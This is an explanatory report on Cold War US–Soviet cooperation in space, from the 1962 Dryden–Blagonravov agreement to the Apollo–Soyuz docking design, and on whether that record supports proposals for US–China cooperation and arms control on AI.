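# What cooperation in space amid superpower rivalry implies for AI arms control

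## What did the rival powers do together in space, and why is it compared with AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union raced in space from 1957, and for much of that time they also worked together. They exchanged some weather data in the 1960s. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, while each country kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, American space shuttles flew to the Russian station Mir, and the two countries then built the International Space Station with Europe, Japan and Canada. Americans and Russians still run it together, despite Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021), the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, counts space among the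 few areas of cooperation that survived Cold War tensions.

Some people credit the joint work with making the two powers less dangerous to each other. Others think that relations improved for separate reasons and that the joint flights followed. The disagreement matters again because some writers now propose joint projects between the United States and China, in space and in AI, and cite the Cold War as proof that such projects can work.

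### Rockets, satellites and the language of arms control

Rockets and satellites are dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military uses. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The Soviet Union demonstrated this in October 1957 when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technical questions, reviewed the full record of cooperation in *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985). The report's chapter on the *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* quotes a specialist who saw Sputnik as proof that Moscow could launch intercontinental ballistic missiles.

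Satellites also have both civilian and military uses. A camera that maps farmland can photograph missile silos, and a navigation signal that guides ships can guide bombs. Roger Cochetti, a former State Department official, notes in *Another Cold War, another space race — and another chance for cooperation* (The Hill, 2023) that satellites are now part of every nation's military operations. Even docking technology has military uses, because a spacecraft that can find, approach and hold another object in orbit has many of the capabilities required for an anti-satellite weapon (one that disables or destroys satellites).

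Washington created NASA in 1958 as a civilian agency and kept its military space programme separate. Moscow drew no clear line between civilian and military work and kept nearly everything secret, which helps to explain why the early exchanges remained limited.

Détente was the easing of US–Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, kind, testing or use of weapons between states that remain rivals, and it does not require them to disarm. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

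A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, an advance notification or a code of conduct, lowers the risk that a state will misread its rival but does not limit weapons. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state that cannot send inspectors may still have its own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites, which are known as national technical means. The same rockets that alarmed each side also launched the cameras with which it could count the other's missiles.

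### A timeline

- **July 1957 to December 1958:** Scientists from 69 countries, the two rivals included, take part in the International Geophysical Year.
- **December 1962:** NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agree to share data on weather and the Earth's magnetic field.
- **24 May 1972:** Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin sign a space cooperation agreement in Moscow that provides for a joint docking.
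- **17 July 1975:** Apollo and Soyuz dock in orbit, and the crews shake hands.
- **1982:** Washington lets the 1972 agreement lapse after Poland declares martial law.
- **December 1993:** The United States invites Russia to join its space station partnership.
- **1995 to 1998:** American shuttles dock with the Russian station Mir.
- **1998:** Assembly of the International Space Station begins.
- **2011:** Congress passes the Wolf Amendment, a law that restricts NASA's work with China.

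Some of these efforts were much more substantial than others. During the International Geophysical Year, a collaborative study of the Earth and its surroundings, the Soviet Union shared almost nothing in advance about its satellites, and cooperation in space remained token. The 1962 agreement also disappointed the Americans. Soviet weather data arrived late and was of poor quality, and a joint study of space biology did not appear until 1975. Serious work began later, with the 1972 agreement, which NASA's *The United States and the Soviet Union Sign a Space Cooperation Agreement* traces to two years of detailed talks on a common docking system, held during détente. Logsdon and Millar's *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight* (2001) treats the 1993 invitation as the centrepiece of a group of agreements that Washington made with Moscow in the two years after the Soviet Union fell.

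### Who draws lessons from this record

Most people who cite Apollo–Soyuz today want something like it with China. Cochetti does, despite the Wolf Amendment. In *Carving out space for peace*, the Norwegian writers Syse and Syse (2025) cite the mission as proof that rivals can lay the groundwork for cooperation during a conflict. In *The case for the United States and China working together in space*, the Atlantic Council regrets that American-led and Chinese-led groups of countries are now planning separate bases on the Moon.

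The most concrete proposal comes from Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, in CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* (2025). Swope proposes that the United States offer China a joint project on astronaut safety, to confirm that American spacecraft can dock with Chinese ones and with China's space station, so that a crew in trouble has somewhere else to go. The project would use only equipment and skills that China already has, to keep American technology out of Chinese military hands. Swope adds that work on safety might build trust, a "building block" for talks on matters such as trade, and that an offer of cooperation with NASA might serve as a "sweetener" in a trade deal.

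The safety case doesn't depend on whether cooperation improves relations, because a compatible docking port is useful to a stranded crew whatever their governments think of each other. The political case depends on the claim that Apollo–Soyuz lessened tensions and built trust with the Soviets, but the essay offers no evidence for it. Swope concedes that a joint project could not bridge wider policy differences. He describes the mission as the result of nearly two decades of work by officials and scientists, rather than a product of détente or an independent effort to lessen tensions. That may be right about its origins, but it doesn't establish how the mission then affected relations on the ground.

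AI raises a similar question because the same chips, models and engineers serve both civilian and military purposes, and because the two leading countries regard each other as rivals. If joint work in space helped to restrain an arms race, joint work on AI might do the same. If the work in space did not help, diplomats would do better to negotiate limits and checks on AI directly.

Writers who compare AI with the Cold War draw on different parts of it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the treaties. He calls for a new détente based on AI arms control, meaning agreed limits between rival states on the development or use of dangerous AI, whether military or general-purpose. China trails the United States in compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems) and in frontier models (those at or near the highest capability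 available at the time), and Ferguson thinks this gives Beijing a reason to negotiate now. Yet he also notes that the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, which suggests that a lagging power will wait. He answers that China has more to fear from American pre-emption than the Soviets had in the late 1940s, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly and showed restraint.

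Anthony De Luca-Baratta looks instead to scientific exchange. His National Interest article, *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, proposes a joint AI safety institute modeled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the superpowers founded with other countries in 1972 and which avoided serious trouble with espionage by doing no secret research. The economist Stephen Roach, in *From Russia With Love*, uses the space station as the model for large joint science projects, including in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go as far as proposing a shared laboratory. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) relies on a precedent from outside space, in which Washington and Moscow helped each other prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

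Of these precedents, SALT I limited weapons, but the space station and the systems institute did not, and the nuclear safety work made arsenals less prone to accident without making them smaller. Running a laboratory together therefore does not by itself show that rivals will accept limits on what they build. Some critics reject even the treaty model for AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage.

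### Four explanations

Spillover is the claim that cooperation in one field produces trust and agreement in others. It goes back to David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar whom *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998) describes as almost the founding father of the functional approach to world government. Mitrany set out this approach in the early 1940s, especially in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He argued that states should begin with practical tasks they share, such as health or transport, and hand them to specialised agencies. As people came to value the agencies' benefits and experts got used to working across borders, the method would spread to further tasks and gradually leave fewer causes of war. The planners of the United Nations took account of these ideas when they designed its specialised agencies. The political scientist Ernst Haas later popularised the word "spillover" in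 studies of European integration, where cooperation in one economic sector creates pressure for cooperation in the next.

Functionalism assumes that governments will leave the technical work alone, and that the work lies some distance from the causes of their quarrel. Space fits these assumptions badly because the engineering is itself part of the military contest. Another difficulty is that cooperation can depend on trust as much as it produces it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that for the more complex technologies, the two sides needed a high degree of trust before they could share information at all.

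AI offers a little recent evidence on whether joint research leads governments to cooperate. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), but their governments have cooperated little. The two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, but little else has come of years of joint papers.

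Accompaniment is the opposite claim, that cooperation follows political improvement and does not cause it. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 review leans this way. It found that space cooperation had "tended to follow the course" of overall relations, peaking at the height of détente and falling to almost nothing by the early 1980s, and it saw no evidence that cooperation could have far-reaching effects on foreign policy. The office's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) reached a similar view of the next decade, crediting a broad political rapprochement with making the Shuttle–Mir flights possible. Cooperation in other sciences followed the same pattern. In 1972 the superpowers also signed an umbrella agreement that launched 11 joint working groups, and Carey, in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, describes the whole arrangement as at the mercy of political relations.

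A third possibility is that a joint flight continues the rivalry, with each side competing for prestige by trying to look cooperative before a world audience. Around the time of Apollo–Soyuz, the Soviet press implied that the USSR led in space flight and attributed this to Marxist ideology. American critics feared that the flight would make the Soviets look like technical equals. *Howdy Partner!*, an article on the mission's symbolism, interprets it as an attempt by the Nixon and Ford administrations to advertise détente, which opponents of détente then turned into a symbol of escapism.

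The last explanation is leverage, where one side offers access to a joint project in exchange for a specific concession. Swope's "sweetener" is an example. Cold War officials argued about a broader version called "linkage", which also covered withdrawing cooperation as a punishment. The record of that practice is poor. By 1985 few people in Washington believed that cancelling a space programme would change Soviet conduct on anything substantial, and those who defended the 1982 lapse defended it as a protest. A National Academy of Sciences study of the time found little conclusive evidence that signing or ending a science agreement had done much to sway another country's policy. NASA officials also warned that broken ties are hard to repair.

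### How to tell them apart

More than one of these explanations may be true, either at once or in different periods, but a historian would expect each to leave different evidence in the record.

| Test | Spillover | Accompaniment | Rivalry by other means | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | Joint work, then better relations | Better relations, then joint work | Either | An offer, then a concession |
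| What did decision-makers say in private? | That trust was carrying over | That the project marked a thaw already under way | That it would win prestige | That it had a price |
| What happened to weapons meanwhile? | Restraint grew as joint work deepened | Restraint followed treaties and politics | Little changed | Restraint on the point in the bargain |
| What happened when relations soured? | Joint work held and softened the quarrel | Joint work shrank or stopped | Each side kept it while it looked good | The side that offered it took it away |
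| Does a negotiating record link the two? | Not needed | Not expected | Not expected | Essential |

Each of the tests has weaknesses. Whether cooperation came before détente depends on where one starts counting. Swope begins in the late 1950s, which puts cooperation well before détente, but a count from the docking talks of October 1970 puts the two side by side. The May 1972 summit makes the order even harder to establish, since Nixon signed the space agreement on 24 May and the missile agreements two days later. Private statements are better evidence than speeches, because both governments routinely praised peaceful cooperation in public, but Soviet archives are hard to reach. The weapons test can also mislead, because if arsenals stop growing during a joint project, a general thaw may have caused both.

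The space station has outlasted two invasions. Roach attributes this to its design, in which Russia supplies the thrust and the United States supplies the power, so neither can run it alone. That would explain why the partnership survived, but it does not show that the partnership restrained anyone's army.

Where it exists, the negotiating record is the best test of whether cooperation in space spills over into arms control. At the first American–Soviet talks on space, in March 1962, the Soviet side said that cooperation could be much larger if disarmament negotiations succeeded, according to NASA's official history, *The Partnership*. The Soviet negotiator, Anatoli Blagonravov, also raised American nuclear tests and spy satellites. His counterpart, Hugh Dryden of NASA, replied that his authority covered only technical matters. Moscow was asking for arms control before large joint projects,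 whereas spillover requires the cooperation to come first.

This evidence comes from very few cases. The United States and the Soviet Union flew one joint crewed mission. Shuttle–Mir and the space station form a single continuing partnership, with a Russia much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. China's exclusion from work with NASA is one contrasting case, but China is a rising power with its own space station and differs from the Soviet Union of 1975 in too many ways for a controlled comparison. France cooperated with the Soviets in space science more continuously than any other Western country and did not break off dramatically when politics worsened, but it was not in a strategic arms race with Moscow.

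## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to fly together?

For the first twelve years of the space age, the United States usually proposed cooperation and the Soviet Union usually declined or did not reply. In March 1970, NASA administrator Thomas Paine told the *New York Times* that the agency had tried to open discussions with the Soviets 27 times in a decade. Two months later, the Soviet leadership agreed to talk about docking two spacecraft in orbit.

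The small exchanges of the 1960s went badly, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed three treaties on nuclear weapons and outer space, in 1963, 1967 and 1968, before they did anything substantial together in space. If spillover from small exchanges had led them to fly together, those exchanges should have gone well and agreement on weapons should have come later.

### Disarmament first

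In January 1961 President Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to join American work on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, welcomed the idea in a letter the next month but added that a settlement on disarmament would create the right conditions for it, as Ezell and Ezell recount in *Competition Versus Cooperation*. After Yuri Gagarin became the first human in orbit that April, Leonid Sedov, an academician who spoke for the Soviet space programme abroad, repeated the condition. American officials hoped to keep cooperation in space separate from other issues and expected its success to improve relations elsewhere, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*. Soviet officials held that the other issues, disarmament above all, had to be settled first.

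Kennedy tried again in person at the Vienna summit on 3 and 4 June 1961, suggesting that the two countries go to the Moon together. Nine days earlier, he had committed the United States to landing a man there. Three accounts agree that Khrushchev ultimately refused because of disarmament, but they differ on what he said first. Ezell and Ezell have him answering "all right" and then deciding that the venture was impractical because the rockets had military uses. Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* has him refusing, then asking "Why not?", then refusing again, citing disarmament. Watanabe (2009), in *The Kennedy Administration and Project Apollo*, dates the acceptance to 3 June and the refusal to the following day.

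Kennedy made the offer in private, and the public learned of it only in September 1963, according to The Space Review. He would have gained little from a private offer if he had only wanted to look cooperative. Watanabe thinks Kennedy feared that Apollo would make the rivalry too intense. Kennedy had already sounded out Moscow through his brother Robert, who met Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer at the Soviet embassy, three times in the week of the Apollo speech.

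Khrushchev's objection had a technical basis. The rocket that carried Gagarin was an adapted intercontinental missile, so a joint Moon flight would have taught American engineers a lot about what Soviet missiles could lift. He probably also wanted to hide that the "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, on which Kennedy had campaigned, did not exist, since he benefited as long as people believed in it. But making general disarmament a condition was also a convenient way to say no, because nobody expected it soon. Moscow later signed a small space agreement in 1962 and a large one in 1972, both without general disarmament.

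Spying made even weather research hard to share. When the Soviets shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in May 1960, NASA put out a cover story that one of its weather research planes had gone missing. NASA wanted Soviet scientists to help study cloud photographs from its Tiros weather satellite, partly to prove that Tiros was harmless, but Moscow denounced the satellite as another U-2. In November 1961 Soviet delegates applied for visas to attend a satellite workshop in Washington but did not come.

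### The small agreement of 1962

Moscow softened its position over the following winter. The *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* attributes the change to the Berlin crisis and the Soviet break with the Chinese Communist Party, which together led Soviet leaders to reconsider their whole stance toward the United States. In December 1961 the Soviet Union supported a United Nations resolution on cooperation in space. In February 1962, when John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, Khrushchev sent congratulations and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. Kennedy told reporters that the United States now had "more chips on the table".

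NASA's *Khrushchev-Kennedy Letters* covers the correspondence that followed. On 20 March Khrushchev wrote that the scale of cooperation was "to a certain extent related" to disarmament, so weapons now limited joint work but no longer ruled it out. Building spacecraft together for the Moon or Mars would still have to wait. He also listed smaller projects, including a pact on rescuing crews and recovering spacecraft that came down by accident. Rescue was also the theme the two sides finally agreed on in 1970.

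*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* reported that Moscow still cited disarmament as a condition of "intimate and extensive" cooperation, but no longer necessarily of modest projects. Rusk also warned that the Soviets would probably press a formal proposal to ban military reconnaissance from space. At the first talks that March, the Soviet negotiator, Blagonravov, had urged Dryden to use his standing as a scientist to persuade Washington to accept a ban. A ban would have deprived the United States of its best means of verifying later limits on missiles.

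Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, was unsure whether his government wanted real cooperation or only a display of it. On 18 May he asked George McGhee of the State Department, who assured him that Kennedy would go as far as the Soviets would. According to NASA's *The First Dryden-Blagonravov Agreement*, Dryden and his Soviet counterpart then met in Geneva and agreed on three projects in only 12 days. The two countries would coordinate weather satellites, map the Earth's magnetic field, and run radio experiments with Echo II, an American balloon satellite that reflected signals back to the ground. Neither country would put its instruments on the other's spacecraft. NASA's negotiators had chosen this limit because of earlier disappointments.

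During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy ordered officials to take no further action on the agreement until the crisis was over, and the two governments did not announce it until 5 December.

The cooperation produced little, in the weather exchange and elsewhere. The two countries exchanged no satellite data on the Earth's magnetic field. The Soviets received signals by way of Echo II but declined to transmit any. Part of the problem was that Soviet scientists lacked good equipment for processing data, and part was secrecy. James Webb, then NASA's administrator, complained in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs* (Webb 1964) that Soviet scientists had refused to describe the instruments on their Mars probe, so the Americans could not interpret its measurements. He also told President Johnson that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had missed the deadlines for most of the tasks it had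 accepted.

NASA officials disagreed about how much the scientists could achieve by themselves. Dryden believed that Blagonravov and his colleagues were a relatively liberal group, and that the Soviet leadership had given them some freedom but might take it away. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, doubted that technical cooperation was ever free of the party line, and thought that scientists facing a national need behaved much like other patriotic citizens. NASA's historians sided with Frutkin. The episode fits poorly with Mitrany's functional approach, which relies on experts getting used to working across borders, because Dryden and Blagonravov worked well together but each project still went only as far as the Soviet government allowed.

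### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing

Kennedy repeated the Vienna offer in public on 20 September 1963. *Murdering Apollo*, in The Space Review, quotes him telling the UN General Assembly that the possibilities for cooperation included "a joint expedition to the moon". Relations had improved by then. In July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. His public offer thus followed a success in arms control.

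Moscow gave no clear answer in public. In private, according to Smithsonian magazine, Khrushchev discussed the idea with his son Sergei, an engineer, and they agreed that a joint project would save a great deal of money and protect Soviet prestige. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports Sergei's statement that his father decided in early November 1963 to accept. This account relies on Sergei's memory 34 years after the event, and his father never sent Washington an acceptance.

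It is also unclear what the two countries would have merged. In a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015), the space historian John Logsdon said that the Soviet Union had no lunar programme in September 1963 and decided on one only in 1964. Smithsonian magazine, however, dates official backing for the Soviet Moon plans to 1963. Kennedy's commitment to the idea was uncertain too. Logsdon describes him returning from the Florida launch site on 16 November, six days before his assassination, with fresh enthusiasm for Apollo.

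On 12 November Kennedy had ordered NASA to work out proposals, and Webb delivered them to Johnson in January 1964. Webb wanted to begin by completing the work agreed in 1962. The two sides would then exchange results from their past crewed flights, which the Americans could partly check against their own sources. After that they would trade outlines of their lunar plans, and only then the detailed information needed for joint work. Webb ruled out any project that would leave NASA dependent on Soviet performance. He advised Johnson to give the Soviets perhaps three months to meet their existing promises before making any new approach at the highest level.

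Webb made a large agreement conditional on how well a small one worked. Spillover is supposed to work this way, but the small agreement had gone badly, which gave Washington a reason to wait. The Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in October 1964 and pursued its own Moon landing. The Johnson administration lowered its ambitions, and the war in Vietnam made Moscow even less willing to cooperate. The superpowers still agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when their space cooperation regularly produced only a small amount of weather data.

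### Why Moscow changed its mind

In June 1969 the CIA judged it unlikely that the Soviets would agree to exchange space hardware, but within a year they had agreed to discuss doing so.

| Date | Arms control | Space |
|---|---|---|
| July 1968 | The two governments announce that they will hold talks on strategic weapons | |
| Spring 1969 | | Paine and Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, begin to correspond |
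| 17 November 1969 | SALT, the strategic arms limitation talks, open in Helsinki | |
| 12 December 1969 | | Keldysh concedes that cooperation is still very limited and asks for time to prepare more |
| April 1970 | SALT resumes in Vienna | Keldysh and the minister in charge of the space industry recommend negotiations with NASA |
| 13 May 1970 | | The Soviet leadership decides to open talks |
| January 1971 | | NASA and the Academy sign a broad agreement on space science |
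| May 1971 | The two governments announce the outline of a deal on missiles and missile defences | |
| April 1972 | | Negotiators settle on an Apollo–Soyuz flight in 1975 |
| 24–26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the missile agreements | Nixon and Kosygin sign the space agreement |

The decision of 13 May 1970 came almost six months after SALT opened, and nearly two years after the two governments had agreed in principle to hold arms talks. Cooperation in space therefore cannot have brought Moscow into those talks. The dates do not prove that the arms talks led to cooperation in space, since both may have followed from the thaw.

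The historian Darina Volf looked for the reasons in Moscow archives and published her findings in 2021. She starts from the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that competition is a struggle between rivals for the favour of a third party. In the space race, the third party was a worldwide audience, or officials' idea of what that audience thought, and the prize was prestige.

While the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead in space, an equal partnership would have helped the Americans by acknowledging them as equals. Soviet managers cared a great deal about such appearances. In May 1966 Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the military and space industries, argued for cancelling a crewed flight partly because, without manoeuvres or docking, it would show the public that the Soviet Union had fallen behind. After the American Moon landing in July 1969, a joint flight on equal terms would instead help the Soviets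 look like the equals of the country that had beaten them.

Budget pressure also pushed both programmes toward cooperation. NASA's budget began to shrink in 1967, and Nixon downgraded space from a matter of national security to one domestic issue among many. Soviet space spending had been growing more slowly since 1965. Brezhnev cared less about space than Khrushchev had, and the programme had lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, in 1966 and a cosmonaut in a crash the following year. Soviet newspapers printed defences of the programme against people who questioned its purpose. A joint mission promised both programmes a way to share costs and recover public attention. It also gave each an interest in the other's survival, since a retreat by one would have weakened the other's case for funding.

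Volf infers that Moscow feared being left out as other countries entered the field. Western Europe was expanding its own space effort to depend less on American technology, and China and India had started programmes. In March 1970 Nixon described NASA's meetings with authorities in Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Soviet officials noted in their file on relations with NASA that it had invited all countries to take part in the Viking mission to Mars. A 1975 Soviet report looking back at Apollo–Soyuz listed as its first benefit the Soviet Union's prestige as a nation without which major international space projects would be impossible.

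The file also contained press criticism, including a July 1969 *New York Daily News* article that accused the Soviets of sending useless data and ignoring every proposal. In February and March 1970 the Academy translated two more articles into Russian, one of them the article in which Paine counted his 27 attempts, and the decision to negotiate followed within weeks.

Volf's documents are convincing evidence of what Soviet space officials worried about, but weaker evidence of why the Communist Party's Central Committee, which had to approve the talks, agreed to them. The press criticism of early 1970 cannot have started the change, because Keldysh had already sent his encouraging reply in December 1969, though it may have helped him persuade others. Prestige also does not easily explain 1963, when Khrushchev, if his son remembered correctly, was ready to go to the Moon with the Americans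 while the public still thought the Soviets were ahead.

The *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* also records that some observers at the time preferred a technical explanation. Soviet engineers may have wanted access to American experience with docking. In 1968 Soyuz 3 approached an uncrewed spacecraft but failed to dock with it, and a year later two of three Soyuz craft flying together apparently failed to dock as well. Docking was also an attractive subject for cooperation because it was obviously useful for rescue.

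Once the talks began, the failures of the 1960s helped NASA. When the two agencies negotiated their agreement of January 1971, Soviet officials preferred general language, but the Americans remembered the 1962 projects and insisted on specific goals. The resulting agreement set up five joint working groups with defined tasks and an exchange of lunar samples.

### The Moscow summit and linkage

By April 1972 the technical side was ready. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Soviet officials replaced their planned space station, Salyut, with a Soyuz spacecraft at a meeting in Moscow that NASA kept quiet, and both sides agreed to fly in 1975 if their governments approved. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, then told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the project could go on the summit agenda.

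The diplomats spent little time on the agreement. According to NASA's *The Nixon-Kosygin Summit*, the State Department and the White House began to coordinate a text with Moscow only in the week before the summit. The Soviets sent back a much longer draft on Saturday 20 May, when Kissinger and Secretary of State William Rogers were already flying to Europe. Low spent that afternoon and half the night at the State Department rewriting the preamble, and he cut a section on communications satellites because private companies ran that business in the United States. He settled the final wording by telephone from San Diego on Tuesday evening, and Nixon and Kosygin signed the next day.

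In the summit briefing book, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* listed seven bilateral agreements ready for announcement. They covered space, the environment, health, science and technology, shipping, incidents at sea between the two navies, and a joint commercial commission. Only the naval agreement dealt directly with armed forces. Kissinger suggested that Nixon sign the space agreement himself and leave the others to Rogers or lower officials. He also advised that Nixon would probably not want to spend much time on any of them with the Soviet leaders, apart from commercial matters.

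Kissinger was blunter in his memoirs. He wrote that the technical accords were "not politically significant", although they would show that two industrial powers had interests in common. He recalled that the biggest problem was the quarrel between the White House and the departments over who would get the credit. Kissinger had reason to play down work that others had done, but the ranking in the secret memorandum, written at the time, is much the same. The memorandum also shows why the docking flight stood out from the rest. The president wanted his name on it because the public would notice it, and nobody expected it to settle anything.

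Such agreements fit Kissinger's policy of linkage, which began as a refusal to treat issues separately. If Moscow wanted arms limits or trade, Washington would take account of how Moscow behaved in Vietnam, Berlin or the Middle East. By 1972 Kissinger had added a more constructive version. He expected that as agreements accumulated, more Soviet ministries and leaders would benefit from good relations, and that a leadership with more to lose would think harder before provoking a crisis. Unlike spillover, linkage does not depend on trust, because the Soviets could distrust the Americans completely and still hold back to protect what they had gained. It also differs from a simple bargain, because no single project has to win a particular concession.

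The summit itself offers some support for linkage. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours on 8 May 1972, and Brezhnev still received him two weeks later, which suggests that Moscow had interests it wanted to protect. But those interests included the missile agreements, trade and West Germany's acceptance of Europe's postwar borders, all of which mattered far more to the Soviet leadership than a docking in orbit. Neither Kissinger's memorandum nor NASA's account of the drafting shows anyone trading the flight for a term in the arms agreements.

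NASA's historians thought the space agreement's timetable gave it an assurance of success that the general agreement to limit strategic arms lacked. But this comparison is too favorable to the space agreement, because a docking has to succeed only once, while a limit on missiles has to hold every day for years against governments that might gain by breaking it.

### The historians' dispute

Writers on Apollo–Soyuz have offered several explanations of its origin, and each accounts for a different part of the record. Yuri Karash, in a 1999 book, credits space officials in both countries, who he says came to see cooperation as a sensible answer to their programmes' problems and pushed for it with little interference from politicians. This fits the correspondence between Paine and Keldysh, the choice of docking as a subject and Low's readiness in April 1972. Cross (2022) lends it some support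 in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, arguing that scientists and agency officials built norms of cooperation where Kennedy and Khrushchev left them room to do so. But Dryden and Blagonravov had wanted to cooperate in 1962 and made little progress. Karash's account does not explain why similar officials succeeded eight years later, or why Keldysh needed the Central Committee's permission.

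Other scholars, among them Eligar Sadeh, James Lester and Willy Sadeh (1996) and Olga Krasnyak (2018), treat the mission as a product of détente. NASA also links the docking talks to détente, and the Soviets attributed the change almost entirely to better political relations. Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’* adds that Nixon hoped the mission would in turn help to thaw the Cold War, though his hope is not evidence that it did. Détente explains why Moscow's decision followed the opening of SALT, and why an engineering project ended up as a ceremony at a summit. It does not explain why the two governments chose a joint flight over many other possible symbols. The thaw of 1963 had produced a test ban but no joint mission, so good relations were not enough.

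Volf rejects the choice between politics and professionals as explanations. She argues that the two programmes began to compete at being cooperative because the audience they were trying to impress had tired of the race. Hers is the best of these accounts on the Soviet reversal, because she identifies what had changed for Moscow between 1963 and 1970. She says less about arms control, treating it mainly as one of the things that made the public receptive. If she is right, the flight could fully achieve its aims while the military rivalry continued, because both governments were still seeking an advantage from the flight.

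Swope, the CSIS analyst, credits the long groundwork by officials and scientists. It gave NASA a channel to the Academy, negotiators who knew the other side's habits, and a lesson in how to write an agreement. But the channel had existed since 1962 and had produced almost nothing. NASA's historians knew this effort well and dedicated their book, *Mission to Moscow*, to Dryden and Blagonravov, but they did not see the breakthrough as its natural result. They wrote that Paine's success was "vastly different" from the experience of the previous twelve years.

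## How did they build a joint mission without giving away military secrets?

The engineers shared as little machinery as they could. Each spacecraft, Apollo and Soyuz, flew on its own country's rocket and was directed by its own country's control centre. The two teams jointly designed only the parts where the spacecraft met.

Secrecy shaped the project from the start because the people who built Soyuz worked in the secret Soviet defence industry. NASA's official partner was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which played no part in developing Soviet space technology. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, likens the Academy to a docking mechanism because it connected NASA to an industry that could not appear in public. According to *The Partnership*, before the first docking talks in October 1970, American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers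 all warned the NASA delegation not to hope for early or easy agreement.

### A docking ring that worked both ways

In the 1960s both countries docked spacecraft by pushing a probe on one craft into a cone on the other. Two craft with probes could not dock, so a rescue ship could help only a crew whose craft had the matching half. The docking gear also blocked the passage between the cabins until the crew removed it.

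At the October 1970 talks the Americans suggested fitting an Apollo-type cone into the Soviet craft, but the Soviets did not want to be the passive partner. They also rejected docking with Skylab, the space station NASA was preparing. Jenks explains that the link-up would have required a broad redesign and obliged the Soviets to hand over sensitive details of their own systems without any assurance of getting the same in return.

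Both teams had already been thinking about a replacement for the probe and cone. Caldwell Johnson of NASA and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the lead Soviet docking engineer, described nearly the same idea at the same meeting. Johnson called it "androgynous", because the two halves were alike and either could take the active role.

Each craft carried a ring with three solid guides that pointed outwards like petals. To dock, the active craft extended its ring while the other kept its ring retracted. The guides slid between one another and aligned the rings, and latches caught. Shock absorbers behind the active ring took up the remaining motion. A winch then reeled in the active ring, drawing the craft together until a stronger set of hooks locked them and compressed an airtight seal. The craft could swap roles at the next docking.

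The two teams settled most of this in Moscow in November and December 1971. According to *The Partnership*, they disagreed about the number of guides because their shock absorbers were likely to fail in different ways. The American hydraulic absorbers could leak and collapse, so the Americans wanted four guides and eight absorbers to leave a margin. The Soviet electromechanical absorbers could jam, so the Soviets wanted three guides and six absorbers, with fewer pairs that might stick. The teams agreed on three guides, the Soviet hooks and the American capture latches. Each side could choose its own shock absorbers as long as they absorbed the force of docking.

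Johnson accepted the Soviet design as the starting point because the Soviets had already invested a good deal in it and NASA had invested little in its own. Some colleagues accused him of giving in, and he recalled answering, "we want to get on with the program". Agreeing on the interface also meant revealing something about the machinery behind it, since the Soviets had to explain why the docking gear could be no wider than 1.3 metres. Anything larger would have needed a new launch shroud (the cover that protects a spacecraft during ascent) and new aerodynamic tests.

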